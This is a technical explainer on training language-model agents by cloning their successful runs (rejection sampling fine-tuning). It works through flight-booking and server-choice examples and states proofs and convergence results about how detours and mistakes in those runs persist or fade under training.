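# Behavioural Cloning from Successful Runs: How Imitating Winners Can Reinforce Poor Actions

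## What it means to train on successful runs

Behavioural cloning trains a model by imitation. A developer records what a skilled actor did in each situation, then uses supervised learning to train the model to predict those actions. For AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by clicking, searching or running code, the skilled actor is usually another language model or an earlier version of the same one. These models often fail, so developers check each attempt and keep only those that reached the goal. The new model learns to repeat every action in the remaining attempts.

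The check applies to the attempt as a whole, so an agent can pass even if it wastes a step or takes a wrong one and recovers. The wasted and wrong steps then enter the training data and are treated the same as the good ones. This may not make the agent worse. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that when success is yes-or-no, copying successful runs exactly cannot lower the success rate, though real training only approximates exact copying.

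### A flight booking in six actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 14 May. The agent fills in a search form in a web browser and gets a list of flights. It opens the airline's baggage rules in a new tab, which the task does not require. It then goes back to the list and selects a flight on 15 May, the wrong day. The booking summary shows the date, and the agent returns to the list and selects the right flight. It enters the passenger's details and pays.

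The full record of this attempt is a *run*, also called a trajectory or a rollout. At each point the agent faces a *situation*, $s$, which is everything in the model's input so far: the request, the earlier actions and the pages that the browser returned. An *action*, $a$, is what the agent does next. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and here it is the language model itself. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) sets up agent tasks this way and counts the reasoning that a model writes before a click as part of the action. At the end, a program compares the airline's booking record with the request and gives the run an *outcome label*, $R$, which is 1 for success, as in this run, or 0 for failure.

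Judging single actions requires three more quantities. The *state value* $V(s)$ is the chance of eventual success from situation $s$ if the agent follows its current policy. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of success if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows that policy. The *advantage*, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, is how much the action raises or lowers the chance of success.

Take the moment after the baggage detour, with the list of flights on the screen. The policy selects the right flight 75% of the time and then goes on to succeed in 80% of cases. It selects the wrong day 25% of the time and then succeeds in only 40%, because it corrects the date half the time. So

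$$V(s) = 0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7.$$

Selecting the right flight has an advantage of +0.1, and selecting the wrong day has one of −0.3. The same arithmetic works for the whole run:

| Action | Probability under the policy | V before | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Open the baggage rules | 10% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Select the flight on 15 May | 25% | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
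| Go back and select 14 May | 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Enter the details correctly | 80% | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Pay | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Opening the baggage page has an advantage of zero because the agent still has to choose a flight afterwards, with the same chance of choosing badly. An advantage of zero only means that an action is average for this policy. Opening the page is still a *poor action*, meaning one with a lower value than another action available in the same situation, because the agent could have selected the right flight straight away, which has a value of 0.8. These values don't account for time or expense, so a slow route that always succeeds has the same value as a quick one.

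The six advantages add up to 0.3, the difference between the result, 1, and the run's initial 0.7 chance of success. (The sum is exact because the website in the example responds predictably.) Working out which actions contributed to that gain, and which ones the agent had to overcome, is the problem of *credit assignment*. The outcome label doesn't help with this because all six actions get the same label, 1.

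Six actions is a normal length for a search agent's run. The 36,592 training runs for *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), an agent that uses search tools to answer questions about images, averaged 6.3 turns of tool use. Engineering runs are far longer. In the training data for *OriGent* (2026), a hardware-engineering agent, the median run has 50 turns and the longest has 293. Detours are normal too. *EvoCUA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, notes that successful runs "often contain significant noise".

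### The training procedure and its loss

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Sample. A model attempts each task, often several times. For *OpenSearch-VL* the developers drew five attempts per question from Claude Opus 4.6.
2. Check. A program or a second model labels each finished run. In *Marathoner* (2026), which trains agents for very long tasks, a run gets a 1 only if the result passes every unit test. In *OneSearch-VL* (2026), a research agent for images and video, GPT-4o compares the final answer with a reference answer.
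3. Discard. The developer throws away the runs that failed. The check and the discarding together make up the *success filter*.
4. Fine-tune. The developer trains a model on the remaining runs to predict each action from the situation in which it occurred.

Some developers stop there. Others sample again from the new model and go round once more.

Filtering runs before training matters a good deal. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 over five benchmarks before training. After fine-tuning on unfiltered runs it fell to 0.205, and after fine-tuning on the same number of filtered ones it reached 0.421. The filter mostly prevented damage, since the gain over the untrained model is small. Filtering also has drawbacks. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that successes are scarce on hard problems, so much of the computation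 used for sampling is wasted, and that training only on successes does less to move the model away from the policy that produced them.

Fine-tuning works by lowering a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the recorded actions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau \in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T_\tau} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $D$ is the set of successful runs, $\tau$ is one run, $T_\tau$ is the number of actions in it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Each term is zero if the model gives the recorded action a probability of 1, and grows as that probability shrinks. *Agentic Proposing* (2026), a paper on training a model to write new reasoning problems, gives the loss in essentially this form and calls the step behavioural cloning. The formula contains no $Q$ or advantage, and every action in every successful run has the same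 weight.

A language model's action consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log-probability is the sum of those tokens' log-probabilities, so strictly speaking each token, rather than each action, has equal weight. Song and colleagues compute the loss only on the tokens that the agent produced, although the model also reads the request and the environment's responses, such as web pages.

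Actions with equal weight can still add different amounts to the loss. In the booking run, with natural logarithms, opening the baggage rules adds 2.30 ($-\log 0.10$) and selecting the wrong day adds 1.39. The repair adds 0.69 and the passenger details 0.22, while searching and paying add nothing because the policy already does both every time. The two poor actions therefore account for about 80% of this run's loss. A competent policy rarely makes mistakes, and the actions it rarely takes add the most to the loss when they appear in a run. Only other runs, in which the agent did something better at the same point, can offset the resulting push towards those mistakes.

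### From flight simulators to language-model agents

*Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* (Urbančič and Bratko, 1995) credits Donald Michie with proposing and naming behavioural cloning. The early clones copied people. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a neural network trained on simulated images to follow roads. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned to steer a van in under five minutes by watching a human driver. In an experiment recounted in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), three people each flew 30 flights in a simulator, and a learning program turned about 90,000 logged events into decision trees. The logs contained many spurious actions caused by inattention and inconsistency. The experimenters pruned the trees as far as they could without losing control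 of the plane, and the resulting autopilot flew more smoothly than the logs would suggest, which they called a "clean-up effect". The loss above includes no pruning, and it is lowest when the model reproduces the recorded actions, including blunders, at their recorded frequencies.

The success filter came into language-model training with work on reasoning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on many questions, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the cycle. They explicitly assumed that reasoning that leads to correct answers is better than reasoning that does not. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, or RFT. They sampled up to 100 solutions per problem,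 removed those with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. This raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter version did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to its correct solutions being too similar. In *Aviary*, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) applied the repeated form, *expert iteration*, to agents that use scientific tools. Their small model could not produce any successes at first, so they started it on cloned runs.

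Russo calls the exact, unlimited-data form of the method *success conditioning*. In each situation, it takes each action as often as that action occurs there in successful runs. He places Decision Transformers, which generate actions conditioned on a high future score, in the same family.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls RFT a "standard paradigm for training LLM agents", and recent pipelines support that description. Many of them train on a stronger model's successful runs. *Marathoner* uses 40,820 by Kimi K3, *OriGent* starts from 8,607 by DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, and *VSearcher* (2026), a search agent, uses 1,301 by Gemini-3-Pro. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) mixes runs by a teacher with runs by a preview version of its own agent. Other pipelines train a model on its own successful runs, usually combined with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error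 and reward. In *T²PO* (2026), the model clones its own high-scoring runs before reinforcement learning, mainly to stop it producing malformed actions. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses RFT between two reinforcement learning stages, with about a million examples. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), on agents that operate mobile apps, describes repeated rounds of RFT.

A few of these pipelines check more than the outcome, evidently because their developers did not assume that a correct ending meant every earlier step was good. *OpenSearch-VL* and *OneSearch-VL* both add a second judge that rejects runs with ineffective repetition, and *EvoCUA* uses a judge model to find redundant steps so that training can skip them.

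### Three meanings of "reinforce"

To say that this kind of training "reinforces" a mistake can mean three quite different things.

It can mean a *push*, in that a training step on the booking run, taken by itself, raises the probability of selecting 15 May in that situation. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described this kind of push when he complained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that every wrong turn on the way to a right answer is labelled "Do more of this". He was talking about reinforcement learning, but the complaint also applies to cloning. Russo shows that when a model trains on its own newly generated successful runs, the first cloning step points, on average, in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and differs only in size.

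It can also mean a *net rise*, where the agent takes the action more often in that situation after training on the whole set of runs than it did before. A push does not guarantee a net rise, because the probabilities of the actions in a situation must add up to one and other runs push the competing actions. For example, 1,000 runs might reach the list of flights after the detour. The agent selects the right flight in 750 of them, of which 600 succeed, and the wrong day in the other 250, of which 100 succeed. The filter keeps 700 runs, including 100 that push the agent toward the wrong day. A model that reproduces these frequencies will still select the wrong day less often than before, about 14% of the time instead of 25%.

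It can also mean *survival*, where the trained model still gives the action a substantial probability although a better action was available. The wrong date still has a probability of 14% after training. The baggage page stays at exactly 10%, because runs that include it succeed as often as the average run from that point. When a poor action survives, the agent has learned less than it could have, but it is no worse at that decision than it was before training.

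Karpathy is right that training on a successful run pushes up the probability of its poor actions, and his complaint fairly describes how slowly the method removes a bad habit. But it does not show that poor actions become more likely overall. He called the problem noise, and noise tends to average out over enough runs. In the example, the wrong date became less likely because 600 successful runs used the right date and only 100 used the wrong one. If the developer trains on the booking run alone, the only recorded action in that situation is selecting the flight on 15 May, so the loss is lowest when the model selects that flight every time.

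## What exact copying does to a poor action

When a model copies successful runs exactly, a general formula gives the new probability of any action. By this formula, the probability of the wrong date in the booking example falls from 25% to 14%. The formula also shows which poor actions become more likely, and it leads to a short proof that the success rate cannot fall.

### The update formula

Write $\pi$ for the policy that produced the runs and $\pi_+$ for the policy that copies the successful ones. By definition, $\pi_+(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, given that the run succeeded. Bayes' rule rewrites this as the chance of taking the action and succeeding, divided by the chance of succeeding at all:

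$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(a\text{ and success}\mid s)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

The agent takes the action with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ and then succeeds with probability $Q(s,a)$, so the numerator is the product of the two. The denominator is the state value. For the wrong date, the formula gives $0.25\times0.4/0.7\approx0.14$.

Fine-tuning moves a model towards this policy because matching the recorded frequencies gives the lowest loss. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derived the same update for an older method that trains on every run and weights each action by the reward that followed it. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, this is equivalent to training only on successful runs, although their theorem requires rewards above zero. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating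 Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derived the update while studying agents that learn to reach goals. *Learning from Failures* (2026) proves both the formula and its link to the loss.

Exact copying multiplies each action's probability by $Q/V$. This factor is above 1 exactly when the action has a positive advantage, meaning it is better than the policy's average in that situation. Many poor actions are better than this average even though they are worse than the best available action, so exact copying makes them more likely.

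Copying makes a below-average action less likely, but the action keeps a fraction $Q/V$ of its probability and disappears only if it never leads to success. Since $Q$ cannot exceed 1, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of $1/V$ in one round. This limit is 1.43 where the agent succeeds 70% of the time and 100 where it succeeds 1% of the time, so copying can change behaviour much more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

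### A poor action that gains before it fades

Suppose an agent needs a file and has time to request it from only one of three servers. Server A delivers 20% of the time, server B 60% and server C 90%. These rates depend on the servers, so training cannot change them. The agent starts by choosing among the three with equal probability. After each round of copying, it produces new runs with its new policy, and the next round copies the successful ones.

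| Rounds of copying | Server A | Server B | Server C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 52.9% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22.7% | 76.5% | 82.6% |
| 5 | <0.1% | 11.6% | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| 10 | <0.1% | 1.7% | 98.3% | 89.5% |

Server B is a poor choice, 30 percentage points worse than server C, but the agent uses it more after the first round because its 60% success rate is above the starting average of 56.7%. By the second round the average has risen to 71.2%, so B is below average and the agent starts to use it less. B's initial increase occurs even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. The agent's overall success rate still rises in that round because most of the probability that server A loses goes to C.

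B's share rises for longer when the starting policy is worse. If the agent starts by choosing A 90% of the time, B 8% and C 2%, its success rate is about 25%, well below B's. B's share climbs to 20%, 36% and then 44% over three rounds before it begins to fall. C overtakes it in the fourth round, and after ten rounds B still has about 6%. A developer who stops after one or two rounds, as many do, would have an agent that chooses B far more often than the original did.

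### Why the success rate cannot fall

*The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*, a technical blog post by ml-notes, proves that a model trained to copy successful runs does not learn to gamble in tasks with several steps and random outcomes. Many people expect that it would, because a success filter keeps lucky runs, and the post began as an attempt to prove them right.

The intuition overlooks the runs that the filter removes. When an agent chooses server A and gets lucky, the run enters the training data, but four out of five runs that chose A do not. A's share of the data therefore reflects its average success, luck and bad luck together. (This holds for yes-or-no success but not for score thresholds.)

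The proof has two parts. The first concerns a single decision. Suppose the agent picks one action from the copied policy and then goes back to the old policy for the rest of the run. Its chance of success is

$$\sum_a \pi_+(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)=\frac{\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)^2}{V(s)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{V(s)}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the actions that the old policy would take. The average of $Q$ is $V$, so the variance of $Q$ is $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]-V^2$. Substituting this gives

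$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{V(s)}=V(s)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V(s)}\;\ge\;V(s)$$

because a variance is an average of squares and cannot be negative. In the server example the variance is 0.0822. Dividing by 0.567 gives 0.145, which is the rise from 56.7% to 71.2%.

The second part extends this to whole runs by applying the *policy improvement theorem*, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent uses the copied policy for its first $n$ actions and the old policy after that. With $n=0$ it is the old agent. With $n=1$ it does at least as well, by the inequality above. With $n=2$ it does at least as well as with $n=1$, because the inequality also holds in whatever situation the first action led to. Raising $n$ further never makes it do worse, for the same reason. Once $n$ exceeds the length of the run, the agent follows the copied policy throughout, so the copied policy's success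 rate is at least as high as the old agent's from every situation.

Exact copying never lowers the expected result in any situation. This matters because a new policy usually takes the agent to different places from the old one, and a change that helps in situations the old policy often reached could hurt in others. Štrupl and colleagues used the same variance argument and added that the improvement is strict in any situation where the old policy's possible actions differ in value.

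### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- Success is yes or no. A developer who keeps runs with a score above some threshold loses the guarantee.
- The supply of runs is unlimited, so each action appears in its expected proportion. In a small set, a poor action can be over-represented by chance.
- The model fits those proportions exactly.
- The runs come from the policy that the developer wants to improve, and not from another model or an older version.

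Russo also assumes that the old policy has a nonzero chance of success from every situation, and that the situation includes any history that affects what happens next. A language model's input usually contains that history, unless the developer has shortened it to save space.

Russo puts a number on the cost of an imperfect fit. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained model, $\rho$ the success rate of a policy, and $\Delta$ the amount by which the model's loss on a whole run exceeds the lowest possible loss. Then

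$$|\rho(\hat\pi)-\rho(\pi_+)|\le\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$$

Here $M$ measures how much more often the copied policy visits some situation than the successful runs did. Those runs succeeded partly through luck in how the environment responded, which a model can't reproduce by copying the agent's actions. When the environment responds predictably, the copied policy visits the same situations as the successful runs, so $M$ is 1.

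Even then, an excess loss of only 0.02 per run allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points in the success rate. For a run of 1,000 tokens, that is an average excess of 0.00002 per token, and agent runs are often longer. In the server example, exact copying gains 14.5 points in the first round, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement once the excess loss passes about 0.04 per run. This is the worst case, and a real model's errors may fall on tokens that don't affect the outcome. But for long runs, the theorem guarantees little about a model that fits its training data only approximately.

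The source of the runs matters because the proof compares the new policy with whichever policy produced the data. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that runs from a mixture of policies can cause problems. They studied methods that relabel failures. For example, if a robot sets out for the door but ends up at the window, the developer counts the run as a success at reaching the window. The training data for each goal then contains actions that the agent took while pursuing other goals. Copying improves on the average of all these behaviours, but that average may be much worse than the agent's existing policy for that goal.

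In Eysenbach and colleagues' simplest example, with one decision and two tasks, the final policies scored about 13% lower than the initial ones. In a navigation problem where they requested one goal nine times as often as another, exact updates failed to find a near-optimal route to the rarer goal. The effect depended heavily on the mix of data. On an existing set of benchmark tasks, correcting for the mixture improved the median result by only 3%. The same correction improved it by 149% when they skewed the actions in those tasks and by 62% when they skewed the goals.

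Ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning does not mix goals in this way, because the user's request is part of the situation. An action taken for one request therefore does not count as evidence about another. Eysenbach and colleagues confirm that averaging does no harm when different tasks never share a situation. If the runs come from another model, the proof guarantees an improvement over that model but not over the developer's own.

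### How much one round can achieve

A policy that never gets worse may still hardly improve. In Russo's example, an agent chooses between two slot machine arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. It starts by pulling each equally often, so it succeeds 50% of the time. After one round of exact copying, it pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises to 50.005%. Always pulling the better arm would give 50.5%, so the round has closed 1% of the gap.

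Russo traces the small gain to a quantity he calls *action-influence*, which measures how much the agent's random choice of action affects its chance of success:

$$\mathcal{I}(s)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V(s)^2}$$

It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, or if all the actions it might take are equally good. For the two arms it is 0.0001, and for the three servers it is 0.256.

His main identity links action-influence to the size of the improvement and to how far the policy moves. He measures movement by the *chi-squared divergence*,

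$$\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi_+(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

which is large when the new policy puts much more weight on an action that the old one rarely took. In every situation, the following three numbers are equal:

$$\frac{\sum_a\pi_+(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-V(s)}{V(s)}=\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi)=\mathcal{I}(s)$$

The expression on the left is the relative gain from making one decision with the copied policy. In the server example, success rises from 56.7% to 71.2%, a relative gain of 25.6%. The chi-squared divergence between the old and new choices is also 0.256. In longer tasks the true gain can be larger, because the agent's later decisions improve too.

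This identity explains why slightly harmful actions last so long under copying. An action whose value is 1% below the average loses 1% of its probability in a round. If nothing else changed, its probability would take 69 rounds to halve. Such an action persists because it barely affects the success labels, whereas serious mistakes fade quickly because they have a large effect on success.

A developer can also use the identity to check how much a model has improved. Measuring the improvement directly requires new runs and new success labels, but calculating the chi-squared divergence requires only the two models' action probabilities in situations from the existing successful runs. A small divergence means that the model has improved little. A large divergence is less reliable evidence of a large improvement in a real model, because imperfect training can also change the model in ways that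 don't help. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training.

The identity also leads to Russo's description of copying as a *trust-region* method. Such methods look for the best available change to a policy but forbid changes beyond a certain size, because estimates made with the old policy's data become unreliable for a very different policy. Russo proved that the copied policy is an exact solution to this problem:

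$$\max_{\pi'}\ \sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\ \le\ \sum_s d^+(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s)$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often the old policy visits situation $s$ in an average run, and $d^+(s)$ is how often it visits $s$ in a successful one. The quantity to maximise is an estimate of the gain, ignoring any change in which situations the agent reaches. The constraint limits the total movement. For a given amount of movement, the estimate is highest when each action's relative change in probability is proportional to its advantage divided by $V$, and the update formula produces exactly that change.

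In trust-region algorithms such as TRPO, the developer chooses the size limit. With copying, the data determines the limit, which equals the total action-influence in the successful runs. The chi-squared measure is also unusually strict about rare actions. Russo proved that, under a fixed chi-squared limit, the highest probability a policy can give to a rare action grows only with the square root of the action's starting probability. If an action starts at 1 in 10,000, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows it to reach about 1%, while a limit of 1 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of the distance between policies, would allow about 16%.

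When copying is exact, a rare blunder cannot suddenly become dominant, but an excellent action that the agent seldom tries also spreads slowly. If that action always succeeds and the average success rate is 50%, one round of copying raises the probability of choosing it from 1% to 2%.

### When the agent's own choices decide everything

The servers and slot machines involve chance that the agent cannot control. Text generation does not, because a token that a language model writes is always added to the text, and a fixed checker then accepts or rejects the answer. Exact copying has a very different effect without this kind of chance.

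The probability of a whole run under the copied policy is the product of the new probabilities of its actions, each of which includes a factor $Q/V$. If the environment is predictable, the value of an action equals the value of the situation it leads to. The factors then cancel along the run, so that

$$P_{\pi_+}(\tau)=P_\pi(\tau)\,\frac{R(\tau)}{V(s_1)}$$

where $s_1$ is the starting situation and $R(\tau)$ is the outcome label. Failed runs drop to zero, and every successful run becomes more likely by the same factor. After a single round of exact copying, the agent always succeeds.

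*TailSFT* (2026), a paper on filtering fine-tuning data, uses this distribution as its target and notes that the distribution preserves the original model's relative probabilities for successful answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that rejection sampling fine-tuning trains the model toward the same distribution, but with a limited pool of samples that the model can overfit.

Because exact copying preserves those preferences, it does not favour good successes over bad ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly and concisely 30% of the time, correctly but with a lot of rambling 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. After exact copying, it gives the concise answer 75% of the time and the rambling one 25% of the time. The rambling answer is now two and a half times as likely as before, and further rounds will not change its probability, since every answer the model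 now gives is a success.

The result is similar for the booking agent, because its website also responds predictably. In the 100 successful runs that selected the wrong day, the agent always went back and corrected it. A model that copies the successful runs exactly still selects the wrong day 14% of the time, but it now corrects the mistake every time instead of half the time. Because no successful run contained an error in the passenger details, the model also stops making those errors, and its success rate rises to 100%.

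Selecting the wrong day then has the same value as selecting the right one, so the rate of wrong dates stays at 14% in every later round. By the yes-or-no measure, it is no longer a poor action, but a user watching the agent would still see it choose the wrong flight in one booking out of seven. Removing the habit would require another signal, such as a penalty for each extra step.

Real training falls well short of perfect success after one round, because developers test on new problems, train on a limited number of samples, and fit them imperfectly. The smaller LLaMA model that Yuan and colleagues trained on correct solutions still failed more than half of the grade-school maths problems. But the calculation does show where improvement stops, since once an agent reliably recovers from a mistake, its success labels contain no evidence against making it.

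### What repeated rounds converge to

Russo showed that each exact round leaves the agent at least as good as before, but he left open where a long series of rounds would lead. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that the success rate converges to the highest rate achievable using only actions the starting policy already takes.

Their starting point is the update formula applied $k$ times:

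$$\pi_k(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{Q_j(s,a)}{V_j(s)}$$

where $Q_j$ and $V_j$ are the values under the policy after $j$ rounds. For a single decision with fixed odds, the values of the actions never change, and an action's probability after $k$ rounds is proportional to its starting probability times its success rate to the power $k$. This gives the server figures directly. It also shows how slowly the agent learns to tell the two slot-machine arms apart: it needs 110 rounds before it pulls the better one 90% of the time.

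In the convergence proof, values never fall from one round to the next and cannot rise above the optimum, so they must converge. Suppose that, in some situation, the value of the best action the agent sometimes takes converged to a level clearly above the average there. Copying would then multiply that action's probability by a factor greater than 1 in every later round until it exceeded 1, which is impossible. The average must therefore rise to match the best action. When this is true in every situation, the agent is choosing as well as the available actions allow.

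Štrupl and colleagues had already proved convergence in 2021, but their main theorem requires strictly positive rewards and a *discount*, which makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. A task with one yes-or-no result at the end gives no reward for most of its steps, and they only discussed how the proof might extend to such tasks. Brun and Sun cover these tasks, with or without a discount, under certain conditions, such as that the agent cannot cycle forever while collecting rewards.

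The speed of convergence depends on the kind of problem. For a single decision, Brun and Sun proved that the agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate after at most

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\log E}\log\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

rounds, rounded up. $D$ is the starting probability of the best action and $E$ is the ratio between the best value and the second-best. For the three servers, $D$ is one third and $E$ is 1.5, so the agent comes within one percentage point of 90% after at most 14 rounds. The exact formula shows that nine are enough. The first term grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is fast, but it becomes very large when the two best actions are nearly equal. The other term then gives a limit that doesn't depend on how close they are.

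For discounted problems with many steps, the limit is of order $1/\varepsilon^p$. The exponent depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and on $\Phi$, which is the value of the best action under the starting policy in whichever situation that value is lowest. Unless the discounting is heavy,

$$p=1-\frac{\log\!\big(4\gamma/(\Phi^2(1-\gamma))\big)}{\log\!\big((1+\gamma)/2\big)}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Phi=0.5$, the exponent is about 98. Such a limit is almost useless for predicting how long training would take in practice. Brun and Sun describe their rates as worst-case limits and expect that typical problems may converge faster. For undiscounted tasks with several steps, which include most yes-or-no agent tasks, they prove convergence but give no rate.

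Even the better rates are slow compared with classical methods. *Policy iteration* calculates the value of every action and then always takes the best one. It solves a single decision in one step, and on discounted problems its number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. But it needs the action values, which copying never estimates. Brun and Sun also see advantages in copying, because the policy changes gradually and the agent keeps trying every action that sometimes works, which produces the varied runs that the next round needs.

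Developers run far fewer rounds than these results involve. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared one round of rejection sampling fine-tuning with three, drawing new samples from the latest model each time. Three rounds scored 3.2 percentage points higher on the test set, with an error range of 0.2 to 6.2 points, but gained almost nothing on problems of a different kind. Some of the gain may come from the additional samples and training steps used in the three-round version. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also learns from failed attempts, scored another 7.7 points higher.

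Because exact copying can only reinforce actions that the starting policy already takes, it can also make a poor action permanent. Suppose the agent never requests the file from server C and starts by choosing A and B equally often. Server B's share rises to 75% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three, and continues towards 100%. The agent's success rate approaches 60%, even though server C is available and delivers 90% of the time. More rounds cannot correct this, because the formula multiplies C's starting probability, which is zero.

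## Why small or borrowed sets of runs can make a poor action more likely

The proof that copying cannot lower the success rate assumes an unlimited supply of runs from the policy the developer wants to improve. Real training sets are small, and many come from another model or from attempts at a different task. Training on a small or borrowed set can make a poor action more common even when exact copying would have made it rarer.

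### Sampling error with a few attempts per task

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. The worse one succeeds 30% of the time and the better one 60%. The worse action accounts for a third of all successes, so copying the successful runs exactly would reduce its probability from 50% to 33%.

Now suppose the developer samples only four attempts at each task. Each attempt has a 15% chance of succeeding with the worse action (0.5 × 0.3), a 30% chance of succeeding with the better one, and a 55% chance of failing. The chance that no attempt succeeds with the better action is $0.7^4$. That includes the cases where all four attempts fail, which have a chance of $0.55^4$. Among the tasks with at least one success, the share whose successes all used the worse action is therefore

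$$\frac{0.7^4-0.55^4}{1-0.55^4}\approx\frac{0.149}{0.908}\approx 0.16$$

| Attempts per task | Tasks with at least one success | Of these, tasks where only the worse action succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 33% |
| 4 | 91% | 16% |
| 8 | 99% | 5% |
| 16 | >99.9% | 0.3% |

With four attempts, a model that fits its data perfectly will always take the worse action on about one in six of the tasks it learned from. Its success rate on those tasks falls from 45% to 30%.

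These errors cancel out across many tasks. On average, the worse action still accounts for a third of the successes, so the average success rate on these tasks rises to 50% regardless of how many attempts the developer samples. Sampling error in one round therefore makes the agent worse at particular tasks but not overall. The agent can stay worse at those tasks, because once it stops trying the better action, later rounds have no successes with that action to copy.

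Four attempts is a realistic number. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sampled four answers per maths problem in each round, and *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested versions with one and six attempts per task. Le Roux and colleagues used 16 or 32. Even 16 attempts are enough only if the agent tries the better action fairly often. If it tried that action 5% of the time, then in 61% of the tasks with any success, every success would come from the worse action.

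### Almost every situation occurs once

A language agent has less data about each decision than the number of attempts per task suggests. Its situation includes everything in its input so far, so two runs that reach the same list of flights are in different situations if the agent worded its reasoning differently on the way. After the first action or two, nearly every situation in a training set occurs only once, with one recorded action. That corresponds to the first row of the table, where a third of the successes record only the worse action. If a model learned each situation separately, it would repeat the action recorded there.

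A neural network prevents this by responding in similar ways to similar histories. In the booking example, the many runs that selected the right flight also influence what the model does after a slightly different history in which the recorded choice was wrong. If the differences between histories don't matter to the task, the network in effect pools the runs and comes close to the frequencies that exact copying requires. If they do matter, the network may repeat an action that works in some situations in others where it fails.

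No theorem settles which of these will happen in a given training run. Russo bounds how much an imperfect fit can reduce performance, but otherwise leaves open the effects of finite data and the network's generalisation.

### What a baseline changes

Cloning ignores failed runs, whereas most reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from them too. One might expect the failures to point training in a better direction, but for the first training step on fresh runs they don't, on average. Write $\rho$ for the success rate, $\ell$ for the cloning loss on successful runs and $\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the summed log-probabilities of a run's actions. Russo's result that the first cloning step points in the same direction as REINFORCE then follows in one line:

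$$-\nabla\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\mid R=1\big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]}{\rho}=\frac{\nabla\rho}{\rho}$$

The middle step uses the definition of an average over successes. The last step uses the identity behind REINFORCE, that weighting each run's gradient by its reward gives the gradient of the success rate.

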